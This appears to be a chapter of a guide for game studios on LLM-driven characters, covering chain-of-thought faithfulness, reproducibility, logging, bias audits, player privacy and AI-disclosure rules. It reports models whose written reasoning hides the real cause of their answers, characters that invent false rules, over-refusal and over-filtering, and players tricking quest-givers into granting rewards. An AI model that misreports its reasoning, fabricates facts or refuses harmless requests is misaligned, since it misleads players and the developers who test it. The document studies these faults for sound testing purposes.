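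Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too harsh. Every readable explanation leaves things out, so a missing hint may mean that the reasoning is incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the test with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings and in 60 percent in one, so the written reasoning had some effect on the answers. They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent for one small model but stayed below 50 percent for the two others. When the hint was in metadata or formatting, extra samples barely raised that chance.

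This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it does not help a tester much, because an explanation can be accurate and still omit the cause the tester is looking for.

Planted hints are also artificial, so Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes in real requests. An AI investigator picked out odd behaviour, edited the prompt and collected 30 new replies to each version. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. In another case, which could easily come up in a game studio, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote the real, peace-seeking Wilson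 in 29 of 30 replies, usually without mentioning this in its reasoning. When the investigator replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the number fell to 3.

To test whether models have special insight into themselves, the same team trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. So when a tester asks the shopkeeper why she said something, the answer is probably a guess based on the transcript, and a stronger model reading the same transcript may guess better.

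Automatic checks on a model's stated reasoning are at an early stage. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates a model's internal computation into words at each token of its reasoning, and trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. For now, a studio can get better evidence by editing the prompt and running it again, as long as it can still run the same model.

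### Getting the same output twice

A setting called temperature controls much of the randomness in a model's replies. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, the software can reuse a seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Either method usually reproduces a reply exactly on the studio's own machine, with the same model file, software and hardware. A hosted service is less predictable because its servers handle requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change the rest of the reply. Some services don't accept a seed, and some reasoning models don't let customers set the temperature.

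Fixed settings let a tester replay one case, but they don't keep a character consistent, because players word their prompts differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that the heroine's name in a generated story changed from Sarah to Anna after small changes to the prompt's wording.

A studio may also not notice when a provider changes a hosted model but keeps its name. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 84 to 51 percent between March and June. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of hints, compared with 39 percent in the earlier test. Young thinks more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement probably explain part of the difference, but the hosted model may also have changed between the two tests.

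The simplest protection is to pin the version by requesting a dated release of the model instead of the general name, which always leads to the latest release. However, providers eventually retire dated releases, and a game may stay on sale for much longer. An open-weight model doesn't expire, but the studio should keep both the model file and the software that runs it, because updating that software can change the replies. Quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory, can also change them.

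Regression tests rerun old cases after every update to catch changes that pinning doesn't prevent. For the shopkeeper, the studio could keep 200 prompts with a check for each, such as whether she offers goods she doesn't have. Each prompt has to run many times because one pass may be luck. If a fault appears in none of 30 replies, its true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 replies without the fault. Even a fault in one reply per thousand would affect 200 of the shopkeeper's 200,000 replies a day. Xu and colleagues recommend testing long sessions and hostile players as well.

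Testing cannot keep a game running after the provider withdraws the model. Xu and colleagues point out that an archive of the game would need to include the program, the model, the prompts, the structure of the game's state and records of actual play.

### The shopkeeper invents a rule

Suppose the shopkeeper tells a player that the ferryman refuses anyone without lamp oil. He spends his last coins on a flask, finds that the ferryman takes everybody, and complains. To investigate, the studio needs a log of the exchange:

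| What to log | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the rules, recent conversation and game state as the model received them | Whether the false rule, or something that suggested it, was in the input |
| Any text the game looked up and added to the prompt | Whether the model repeated somebody else's mistake |
| Provider, model name and dated version | Whether the same model is still available |
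| Temperature, seed and other settings | Whether an exact replay is possible |
| Thinking text, if the provider returns it | Possible causes to test |
| The raw reply and the line the player saw | Whether a filter or translation changed the reply |
| The game's actual state, including quest progress | Whether the rule was really false |
| Time, game version and session code | Which release had the fault and which replies belong together |

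Text that a model looks up needs its own log entry because the model can accurately repeat a bad source. *Desperate For Duskbloods News?* (Walker, 2026) describes AI chatbots giving boss-fight tips for *The Duskbloods*, an unreleased game, that came from joke posts on Reddit. A shopkeeper character connected to a fan wiki could mislead players in the same way.

The tester first uses the log to confirm that the ferry had no such rule. He then finds two possible causes in the prompt, an instruction to interest customers in her goods and the player's question, "I heard you need lamp oil for the ferry, is that right?" He runs the original prompt 30 times, and the false rule appears in 18 replies. It appears in 15 without the player's question and in 1 without the sales instruction. The main cause is therefore the sales instruction, not the player's question.

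Karvonen and colleagues used the same procedure. For their test set, they counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less. An automated investigation with 5 to 15 experiments cost them one or two dollars. One of their cases resembles the ferry example. A model invented a file name because its prompt required an answer with "NO other text", and without that rule it pointed out that the file was missing. A shopkeeper told never to admit ignorance could invent a ferry rule for the same reason.

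The replays show what makes the false rule more or less common, but they can't show which stories in the training data made the idea likely, or why the model turned a sales instruction into a ferry rule when it could have offered a discount. They also don't prove what caused this player's reply, since the false rule sometimes appears without the instruction. If the provider has since replaced the model, the replays only describe the new one. Without the prompt, the studio can do little except refund the coins.

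Deleting the sales instruction makes the fault rare but doesn't rule it out. A stronger remedy is what Xu and colleagues call a generate-and-verify pipeline. The model proposes an event or a ruling, and ordinary code checks it against the game's state, for example by confirming that an object exists or that the player can reach a place. If the check fails, the game can prompt the model again or use a line a writer prepared.

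The online game *Where Winds Meet* shows why rewards in particular need such a check. According to GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests*, players typed actions in brackets, and the chatbot quest-givers treated those actions as done and gave them the rewards. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI exploit lets players skip quests* describes a player who got a reward by repeating a character's words back to it until the AI became "confused or exasperated". That phrase describes how the character seemed, and the developer would need the prompts to find the actual cause. If a quest asks for items, checking the player's inventory would prevent both tricks. Conversation is harder to check because a system, usually another model, first has to recognise that a sentence states a rule.

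### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

At about 840 tokens per exchange, the shopkeeper's log takes up less than a gigabyte a day, so it is small enough to keep in full. Privacy is a reason to keep less. Xu and colleagues note that a leak from such a game could expose players' intimate role-play, voices, emotions and habits. The opinion article *Why the Gaming Industry Needs Responsible AI* (2024) warns that monitoring in-game conversations to reduce toxicity may also violate players' privacy.

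European data protection law requires a studio to have a legal basis for keeping these records and to delete them when it no longer needs them. A 2023 checklist by the law firm Taylor Wessing advises studios to tell players what data they process, why, and how long they keep it. Replacing account names with session codes helps, but a conversation is not anonymous if the player has typed her real name or described her divorce. A reasonable policy is to delete logs after a few weeks unless somebody has reported a problem, and to limit who can read them. If the studio uses a hosted model, the provider may keep a second copy for longer.

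The game could also keep recent conversations on the player's device and send one to the studio only when the player presses a report button. The server can sign each reply so that the studio will notice an edited transcript. Storing conversations this way protects privacy much better, but the studio will miss any fault that players don't report. They are unlikely to report a shopkeeper who charges some characters more than others, because each player sees only one price.

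Players' messages can also leak through a studio's other AI tools. GamesRadar+'s *Someone's getting fired* reports an *Arc Raiders* player's allegation that Embark used ChatGPT to answer a complaint and accidentally sent several messages meant for other people.

### Coherence or reasons

Some would say that games need coherence more than explanations, because players want a guard to behave like a guard and don't ask how the software produced him. Some evidence suggests that coherence matters to players. In *Breaking players' expectations*, Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025) used characters from Ubisoft's shooter *Ghost Recon Breakpoint* and had some behave against their appearance, such as soldiers who surrendered and civilians who attacked. Participants watched videos of the characters in one experiment and also played in another. Breaking their expectations changed how they rated the characters'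 intelligence and believability, while coherent and consistent designs reinforced what they expected. The experiments varied appearance and behaviour and didn't involve open conversation, so they provide little evidence about what an LLM character should do.

Opacity can also be part of the appeal. Guo (2026) examines PRTS, a fictional AI system in the game *Arknights* whose explanations are "usable but unverifiable". They give players enough to act on but never enough to be sure of the causes, and Guo argues that working out the causes becomes a form of play. Guo bases this argument on a close reading of the game and does not test it on players.

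Coherence is no longer enough when the model's judgement puts the player at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues describe a spell that works once and then fails under similar conditions, and a suspect whose changed testimony could be a lie or a fault in the model. They think players need reasons tied to the state of the game, such as that a character refused because her trust in the player is low, rather than the model's chain of thought.

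Those reasons are only worth giving if they are true. If the model makes a ruling and then writes a justification, the justification may be as unreliable as the stated reasoning in the hint experiments. If code decides from a trust score and the model only puts the decision into words, the game has a record of the real reason and can check the wording against it. This makes the game less open, however, and much of the attraction of such a game is that players can try things no designer foresaw.

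Research on explanations in games gives designers little guidance here. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), participants predicted the next move of an agent playing a board game, and the researchers recorded whether they relied on the board, earlier moves or earlier explanations, or guessed. That task is very different from working out whether a talking character is lying. *Exploring Personality-Driven Personalization in XAI* (2024) looked at whether players' personalities could guide the choice of explanation method.

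Designers and testers should always get the full record, because their work depends on it and it won't spoil the game for them. For players, the timing of an explanation matters. *Why the Gaming Industry Needs Responsible AI* gives the example of games that secretly adjust their difficulty, where an explanation could make a victory feel less earned or let players exploit the system. A game can explain a failed spell immediately, but a detective game should probably withhold its explanations until the player has closed the case.

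## Testing generated characters and stories for bias

A log can help a studio explain one strange reply, such as the shopkeeper's ferry rule, but finding bias usually requires comparing many replies.

### The harms and where they come from

Bias can cause four main harms in a game. Stereotyped portrayal limits a group to a few traits or jobs, as when every foreign merchant cheats. Absence means a group hardly appears. Unequal treatment affects the players, for example when a quest-giver offers a smaller reward to someone whose character has an Arabic name. Toxic speech includes slurs, threats and sexual harassment. A studio has to test for each harm separately, since a village without women would pass a test for sexist portrayals of women.

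Most of these harms start in the training data. A model that has processed far more text about male blacksmiths than female ones gives "he" a higher probability after "the blacksmith". Data written for games has the same problem. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) measured a male bias of 73 percent in LIGHT, a dataset of conversations that crowdworkers wrote in the roles of fantasy characters. That was the largest imbalance among the datasets the paper compared. A studio that fine-tunes a model on its own old scripts adds the habits of its writers.

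Cleaning the data can also do harm. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found that deleting every page with a blocklisted word from a large collection of web text had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Developers then train their models further to give polite and harmless answers, which hides some prejudices and may introduce other distortions.

### How human writers compare

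Testing generated dialogue for bias requires a human-written baseline, and role-playing games have a good one. *Gender bias in video game dialogue* (Rennick, Clinton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 6.3 million words of dialogue from 13,587 characters in 50 games released between 1986 and 2020. Women speak 35 percent of the words spoken by male or female characters. The gap exists because only 29 percent of the characters are women; the average woman does not speak less than the average man.

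Female characters also apologise 29 percent more than male characters and swear 37 percent less. In *Stardew Valley*, villagers sometimes respond differently to male and female players. Of these differences, 24 percent follow a stereotype, such as offering women salad and men pasta, and none reverses one. More lines do not guarantee a better portrayal. Jessie, a bomb-maker in *Final Fantasy VII*, has 32 lines in the 1997 original and 301 in the 2020 remake, but the share that shows her technical skill fell from 22 to 10 percent, and much of the new material is flirting.

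A model that gives women 35 percent of the dialogue would match the average of past games, which is a low standard. That average is more useful for checking whether a model makes the existing imbalance worse.

### The *Werewolf* experiment

*Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gender affects a model's decisions in *Werewolf*, a party game of hidden roles. Each game had two Werewolves, a Seer, a Guard and three Villagers. At night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role and the Guard protects someone. During the day, the players talk, rate how reliable the others seem and vote on whom to kill.

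GLM-3, a 2023 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, played all seven parts in 96 games, with men and women balanced across the roles. The researchers then returned to a given point in a game and changed the prompt by hiding the agent's gender, telling it that it was male or female, or swapping the genders of all the other players. They checked whether the agent still made the same decision.

Telling an agent its own gender changed more than half of its night actions and votes in every role, except for the Seer's night actions. Zhang and colleagues also compared agents with no stated gender to the male and female versions. At night, the Werewolf was closer to the male version, the Seer to the female one and the Guard to neither. In the trust ratings, all four roles were closer to the male version. But the printed rule for that comparison assigns an agent to the gender its ratings resemble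 less, so this result may be reversed.

The main fairness measure is the share of decisions that stayed the same after the other players' genders were swapped, so an agent unaffected by gender would score 1. In night actions, the Seer scored 0.635 and the Guard 0.353. In votes, the Guard, Seer and Villager scored about 0.44 and the Werewolf about 0.37. Every role scored around 0.12 in trust ratings. By the paper's own figures, the Seer was fairer at night than in voting and the Guard was fairer in voting, although the paper's commentary states the opposite.

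The direction of the bias is less clear than its size. Werewolves chose female victims more often, and Guards were more likely to protect men. Yet women won more often than men as Werewolf, Guard and Seer.

In a further 70 games, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gender labels with seven first names that almost always belong to one gender, such as Scott and Mildred. Agents changed more than half of their votes when the prompt included their name, but the comparison was with prompts that gave no name, so it can't separate the effect of a woman's name from the effect of any name. Agents with male and female names differed very little overall in how well they persuaded other players. Zhang and colleagues also note that agents called Kenneth did badly as the Guard, but the seven names were dealt at random over 70 games, so each name was the Guard only about ten times.

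### What a rerun would add

The fairness scores can't show how much gender mattered, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often an agent changes its decision when given the same prompt twice. They also don't report the temperature, which would at least suggest how random the replies were.

The score of 0.635 could reflect strong bias or only chance variation, depending on how often the Seer chooses the same target in identical reruns. Suppose, for illustration, that it did so 70 percent of the time. Then 30 percent of its decisions would change without any swap. With the swap, 36.5 percent changed, so the swap would explain about 6.5 percentage points. If the researchers had 200 decisions of each kind, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. If the Seer instead repeated its choice 95 percent of the time, the swap would explain more than 31 percentage points, which would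 be strong evidence of bias.

The Guard may also score low because it knows nothing about anyone on the first night. A Guard choosing at random among seven players would repeat its choice only one time in seven. The trust score is low partly because it counts a decision as unchanged only if the agent gives every other player the same rating as before. If each of the six ratings stayed the same 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would match only about 12 percent of the time.

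Other research shows this kind of noise is common. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of identical reruns, with rates ranging from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models.

Even rerunning the same prompt is not a sufficient control, because swapping "he" for "she" also changes the wording, and models react to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they reworded a sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1 percent. They also repeated an earlier study of how models respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Of 24 comparisons, 14 showed a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but 12 of those effects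 disappeared when compared with a rewording of similar size.

The same method can also detect bias. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did. But it consistently lowered the model's odds of "professor", by roughly 40 percent. Counting changed answers, as the *Werewolf* study does, can therefore overstate bias when most of the changes are noise, and miss a bias that is small but consistent.

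*Werewolf* still gives some evidence that agents bring gender into decisions where it should be irrelevant. But it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often they do so, and GLM-3 is too old to represent the models a studio would choose now.

### Newer models as shopkeepers

*FAIRGAMER* (Shi, Huang et al., 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in situations closer to the shopkeeper's. In one task, the model plays a merchant who offers a discount to another character after learning that character's class, race, age or nationality. In the others, it divides points among a team or chooses whether to raid a rival. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and averaged the decisions. They did not test gender.

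Shi and colleagues' score measures how much the decisions vary between identities. For discounts it is 1 / (1 + log(1 + v)), where v is the standard deviation of the discounts divided by their average. A model that treats everyone alike scores 100 percent, and they count anything above 95 percent as fair. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the scores ranged from 76.9 percent for Grok-4-Fast to 85.9 percent for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, so no model reached that level.

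In the test of shop discounts by race, Grok-4-Fast scored 71.7 percent, which means its discounts varied by nearly half of their average size. Qwen2.5-72B scored 97.7 percent, a variation of about 2 percent.

The score has weaknesses as a test for a studio. It shows that prices vary but not who pays more. It also doesn't separate bias from noise, so an erratic merchant scores worse than a steady one even if she favours no one. Rewording the prompts changed one model's scores by up to 10 percent, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Shi and colleagues also left out Claude models because those models often refused to answer. A studio could have the same problem when it tests its own characters.

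Some tests of newer models find no significant bias. Young and Matthews ran 24 configurations of 17 models on medical cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For opioid prescriptions, though, the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points. Results from medical decisions with a fixed set of answers also don't transfer reliably to improvised conversation.

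### Stories and the women missing from them

Bias is easier to find in stories, where the model has to invent nearly everything. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, keeping the storyteller and the family's country the same, and analysed 62,873 stories. Stories for sons used 8.5 percent more words about acting and achieving than stories for daughters, and 6.7 percent fewer about care and belonging. They also used 18.9 percent more words for assertiveness. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between achievement and care shifted in the same direction.

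Nobody would notice these modest shifts in one story, but a game with thousands of generated conversations would repeat them to every player. The hero did not necessarily share the child's gender, so the models were adjusting the story to the listener, much as *Stardew Valley* adjusts its menus.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested whether models leave out female characters. They asked six models to finish a short story about a talking animal, without specifying its gender, and collected 23,800 results. The animal was female in 2.2 percent of the stories and male in 40.6 percent. The rest used "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear". Readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, had earlier completed almost the same story. Of those readers, 13.4 percent made the animal female and 39.8 percent made it male.

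The human survey used only a river setting, and the comparison changes if the models' stories are limited to that setting. The models then made 31.6 percent of the animals male, fewer than the human writers did, and 2.8 percent female. The models mostly used "it" instead of making animals female. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias. They did not test this, and the models differ a lot. GPT-5.1 made 65.2 percent of its animals male, whereas the open model OLMo3 made 11.5 percent male.

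Most of this evidence is in English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compares generated stories in eight languages because earlier work had concentrated on English and a few other well-documented languages. It cites a finding that stories about non-Western children emphasise traditional themes more often than modern ones. A studio could see the same pattern if it asks for a "desert village" and a "northern village" and only one of them has inventions.

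### Portraits, voices, translation and abuse

Image generators have shown larger distortions than text models. Bloomberg analysed thousands of Stable Diffusion pictures in 2023 and found that about 3 percent of the generated judges were women, compared with 34 percent of American judges. That model is old, but the check is easy to repeat. An artist can request a hundred guards, merchants and beggars with no other details, and someone can count who appears in each role.

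Bias can also affect players who speak to characters through a microphone, because the game first has to turn their speech into text. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with American speakers. On average, the systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Recognisers have improved since, but a studio should still test its own with a range of accents, because a character that works well for other players seems rude or stupid to a player it keeps misunderstanding.

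A translation often has to specify details that the original left open. "The doctor" has to become *Arzt* (male) or *Ärztin* (female) in German, and Japanese has several words for "I" that suggest the speaker's age, gender and class. In 2019 Stanovsky and colleagues tested six translation systems on eight languages, and every system made gender errors that followed stereotypes about jobs. Human translation doesn't always add bias. When Rennick and colleagues compared the Japanese script of *Chrono Trigger* with two English versions, the female share of the dialogue differed by no more than 0.7 percentage points. There is much less evidence on how current LLMs translate whole games, so for now a native speaker has to review the script.

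How toxic a model's replies are depends partly on the character it plays. In 2023 Deshpande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a series of personas, many of them historical figures, and collected more than half a million replies. Some personas made the replies up to six times as toxic. A studio that tests a model without a character's personality in the prompt is therefore testing something different from what it ships. Testing also needs to include hostile players, like the ones who got *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader to swear.

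### Auditing the shopkeeper

The audit starts with a written list of attributes that should not affect how the widow treats a customer. Candidates include gender, real-world ethnicity, age, disability and dialect. Some attributes may legitimately matter. Shi and colleagues count a discount that depends on a character's class as bias, but a designer might intend the widow to charge members of her late husband's guild less. Intended discounts go on a separate list, with their sizes.

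The studio then needs perhaps 20 requests that the character could answer unfairly, such as haggling over rope, asking for credit, reporting a theft or asking whether the bridge is safe. It puts each request into the full prompt that the game would send, including her personality, rules and stock.

Then the studio runs a counterfactual test, changing only the customer's name:

| Condition | What the studio changes | Replies |
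|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Five English men's names | 1,000 |
| Three test groups | Five English women's, five Arabic men's and five Arabic women's names | 3,000 |
| Rewording control | One neutral word in the request, with the reference names | 1,000 |

Each thousand replies comes from 20 requests, sent ten times with each of five names. The repeats show how much her replies vary when the request stays the same, and the rewording control shows how much they vary after a trivial change. The rewording should alter about as many words as a change of name does. By the earlier estimate of 0.31 Wh per short request, the 5,000 replies use about as much electricity as five hours of play on a PC.

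Five names per group are necessary because a model may respond differently to one particular name. Suppose a generated character refuses credit to the reference group 10 percent of the time and to Arabic men 22 percent of the time. If the refusal rates for the five Arabic names range from 20 to 24 percent, the group is probably the cause. If one name is refused 62 percent of the time and the other four 12 percent, the average is still 22 percent, but the problem lies mostly with that one name, which may belong to a notorious person.

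Names reveal only part of a player's identity, so the studio should also test versions in which the player states a gender or writes in dialect. Some test conversations should last ten or more exchanges, because the player's earlier remarks stay in the prompt.

The studio should set its thresholds before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to choose ones the shopkeeper passes. The limit for prices can be strict, such as a 2 percent difference between groups. For credit, the studio might act on any gap of more than five percentage points that is also clearly larger than the gap that rewording alone produces. About 200 replies per group are enough to detect a rise in refusals from 10 to 20 percent, but detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent requires nearly 4,000. If the audit makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, one of them will probably look significant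 by chance. The studio can rerun that comparison with new prompts before it changes anything.

A single slur should fail the test, but passing can't rule out a rare fault. Even after 4,000 replies without a slur, the character could still produce up to about 150 slurs a day.

Numbers can't capture tone. The widow may charge everyone the same but call some customers "my dear" and ask others to keep their hands where she can see them. Someone has to read a sample of the replies, ideally in pairs that differ only by group, with the names removed and the order shuffled. Three reviewers can rate each pair for warmth, suspicion and respect. In the bedtime-story study, three human reviewers agreed well with each other, but word counts matched their judgements only for care and warmth, and hardly at all for ability. A GPT model acting as judge also agreed poorly with them. A studio can use an automatic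 judge to find replies worth reading but shouldn't rely on it for the final judgement. Reviewers should include people from the groups concerned and native speakers of each language in the game.

Checking characters one at a time can't show which groups are missing, so the last part of the audit covers the whole cast. The studio counts how many characters belong to each group, how much they say, which jobs they hold and who talks to whom. Rennick and colleagues found that female characters speak directly after other female characters 11 percentage points less often than they would if the lines came in random order, a pattern that is hard to notice when writing one scene at a time.

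The results apply only to the version the studio tested. In the medical cases, the same reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of replies, depending on the model and its settings. The studio therefore needs another audit whenever it changes the model, prompt or temperature.

### Remedies and their side effects

The most reliable way to prevent unequal treatment is again to have code make the decision and the model only put it into words. A customer's name then can't raise the price of rope, but the code can still give a fixed discount for a good argument.

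Removing identity details from the prompt helps when the shopkeeper doesn't need them. The model can still infer gender from a first name, as the *Werewolf* agents did, or background from the way someone writes. Removing names as well would stop the shopkeeper from greeting regular customers by name.

Telling the model to be fair has mixed results. Shi and colleagues added an instruction that class, race, age and nationality must not influence decisions. DeepSeek-V3.2's average score rose from 77.9 to 83.6 percent, but its score for discounts by age fell from 82.1 to 71.6 percent. The instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the traits it was supposed to ignore. A studio that adds such an instruction has to repeat the whole audit, including the tests the shopkeeper had already passed.

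*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a model explains the skew in a batch of its own stories and receives that explanation in the next prompt. This can help even if the explanation doesn't identify the real cause, so testers only need to check whether the next batch is better balanced.

Asking a model to avoid stereotypes can lead to the neutrality that Finkley and colleagues found, where sexist portrayals of heroines decrease only because the model writes fewer heroines. A studio can avoid this by choosing each character's gender, age and origin itself, or drawing them at random, before the model writes anything. If it draws them at random, the order matters. *Daggerfall*, a role-playing game from 1996, gives ordinary townspeople an equal chance of being male or female, but its code first decides who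 is a guard and makes every guard male. Rennick and colleagues suggest that writers develop a character as a man and then change him to a woman before release, to get around unconscious assumptions.

Adding diversity without regard to the setting also fails. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it had produced racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

Filters can catch toxic replies before players see them, but a strict filter also blocks harmless ones. In 2021 the makers of *AI Dungeon* introduced a filter against sexual content involving children, a real problem in the game. Players complained that it also stopped innocent stories, including one that mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. Over-filtering can also treat players unequally. If the word "gay" triggers the filter, a player who says he is gay gets a canned refusal instead of a conversation.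 The audit should therefore count both insults and refusals for each group.

### Characters who are meant to be prejudiced

Writers often object that fiction needs prejudiced characters. A game about a segregated city would be dishonest if every landlord welcomed every tenant, and a widow who distrusts strangers is more interesting than one who likes everybody. Removing all prejudice from characters would also remove stories in which players confront it.

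Bias tests should not demand that every character be nice, and current models already lean too far in that direction. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels from hero to villain. Another model scored how well each performance fitted the character. The average fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains, with the biggest drop between flawed but decent people and selfish ones. The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. Under the scoring formula, the gap between heroes and villains amounts to about one extra minor slip per performance, and an automatic judge may be bad at assessing acting. Still, a studio that wants a character whose bigotry is subtle will probably get one who is openly hostile.

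But the objection doesn't apply to prejudice that nobody at the studio chose. A writer who makes the widow suspicious of people from the coast can decide why she is, how it shows and what would change her mind. When a model makes her suspicious of Arabic names, nothing in the story explains it, and the player she distrusts may have an Arabic name in real life.

If a character is meant to be prejudiced, the studio can write that prejudice into the audit. The specification might say that a shopkeeper charges coastal customers 10 percent more and speaks to them coldly until they help with the flood. The test passes only if the price gap appears, stays at about 10 percent, ends when it should and affects no one else. For live dialogue, prejudice against an invented people is usually safer than prejudice against a real one, although an invented people can carry a real stereotype, as greedy hook-nosed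 goblins do. For prejudice against real groups, a writer should prepare the lines and the model should choose only when to use them, because a model improvising a racist's opinions can produce lines that no writer would have approved.

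## Telling players that generative AI was used

A studio that has listed its models, kept its records and audited its characters has the facts it needs to tell players how it used generative AI. The facts it must publish depend on where it sells the game.

### What stores and laws require

In January 2024 Valve began accepting most games with AI assets, but required studios to disclose their AI use. A studio now describes that use in Valve's survey, and Steam shows the description on the game's store page. The studio must promise that neither its pre-generated nor its live-generated content is illegal or infringes anyone's rights. Players can report illegal live-generated output through Steam's in-game overlay.

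Valve's disclosure rule originally covered anything made with AI tools, including code. In January 2026 Valve narrowed it to content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, story and translations. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) attributes the change to developers' complaints that the label alone was drawing bad reviews. The boundary is still a little vague. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Valve's text gives little attention to tools that speed up development but contains no blanket exemption for generated code.

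Other stores have their own rules. *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) reports that the independent store itch.io introduced a filter for AI content in November 2026. Steam has no such filter, although some of its users have asked for one. The rules of the two big phone stores focus more on live generation. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from inside the app, and Apple requires an app to get permission before it shares personal data with another company's AI.

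In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It has four duties, and three of them can affect a game with characters like the shopkeeper:

- The provider of a system that talks with people must make sure they know that it is an AI, unless this is obvious from the context.
- The provider of a generator must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Under the agreement that the EU's legislators reached in May 2026, generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
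- Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning AI-made pictures, sound or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events, must disclose it. For an evidently fictional work, a notice that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough.

The fourth duty covers systems that infer people's emotions or sort people by biometric traits, so it applies only to games that do this through the player's camera or microphone.

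Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires less disclosure from games than many players assume. A painted portrait of a widow in a fantasy village needs no notice because nobody would mistake it for a photograph of a real person. The Act also doesn't require a studio to say that a model drafted her sixty recorded lines. A clone of a famous actor's voice, however, could count as a deepfake. If a model generates a shopkeeper's replies live, the studio is probably a provider under the Act and must make sure players know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. It is obvious in a single-player game, but may not be in an online world where other players also run shops. There, one line on the screen when a conversation starts would be enough. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

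China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has its own notice requirements. A studio selling worldwide will find it easier to write one full disclosure than to work out each country's minimum requirements.

### How many games disclose AI use

In October 2026, 49.9 percent of the games released on Steam disclosed the use of generative AI, compared with 1.7 percent in January 2024. News reports took both figures from a Reddit user's post. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示* (松本, 2026) describes the count in most detail. The user collected the AI flags in Steam's data for about 63,600 games released since January 2024 and grouped the games by release date. The share disclosing generative AI was 13.2 percent for 2024, 24.0 percent for 2025 and 40.1 percent for 2026 up to the time of the count.

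January 2024 is a misleading starting point, because Valve had only just introduced the rule and most games released that month had already gone through its checks. *Three years of AI on Steam*, a separate census of 53,597 games by fragwyz, found that the share disclosing AI jumped from about 1 percent to about 7 percent in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the rule came out. Disclosure has risen about sevenfold since that February, compared with nearly thirtyfold since January. Even the growth since February has been faster than fragwyz expected. When the census ended in July 2026, about a third of new games disclosed AI, and fragwyz projected that the share would reach half in 2027 or 2028.

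Using archived store pages, fragwyz found that 22 percent of the AI-flagged games with significant revenue had added the flag after release, mostly around Valve's rewrite of January 2026. These late flags raise the figures for earlier years, making the increase look more gradual than it was. The October figure could also rise as developers update their pages.

The 49.9 percent is a share of releases and a poor measure of what people play. 松本 reports that among games released in 2026, 47 percent of those with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, against 14 percent of those with at least a thousand. The figure also combines very different uses of AI. Developers mention art in 63 percent of disclosures, text or translation in 30 percent, music in 21 percent, code in 16 percent and voices in 7 percent. Only 3 percent of the games with a disclosure generate content during play, and 8 percent used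 AI only for the store page. A game with one generated painting gets the same flag as a game whose whole cast is improvised by AI. Since developers report their own use, the figure also leaves out games whose developers used AI without disclosing it.

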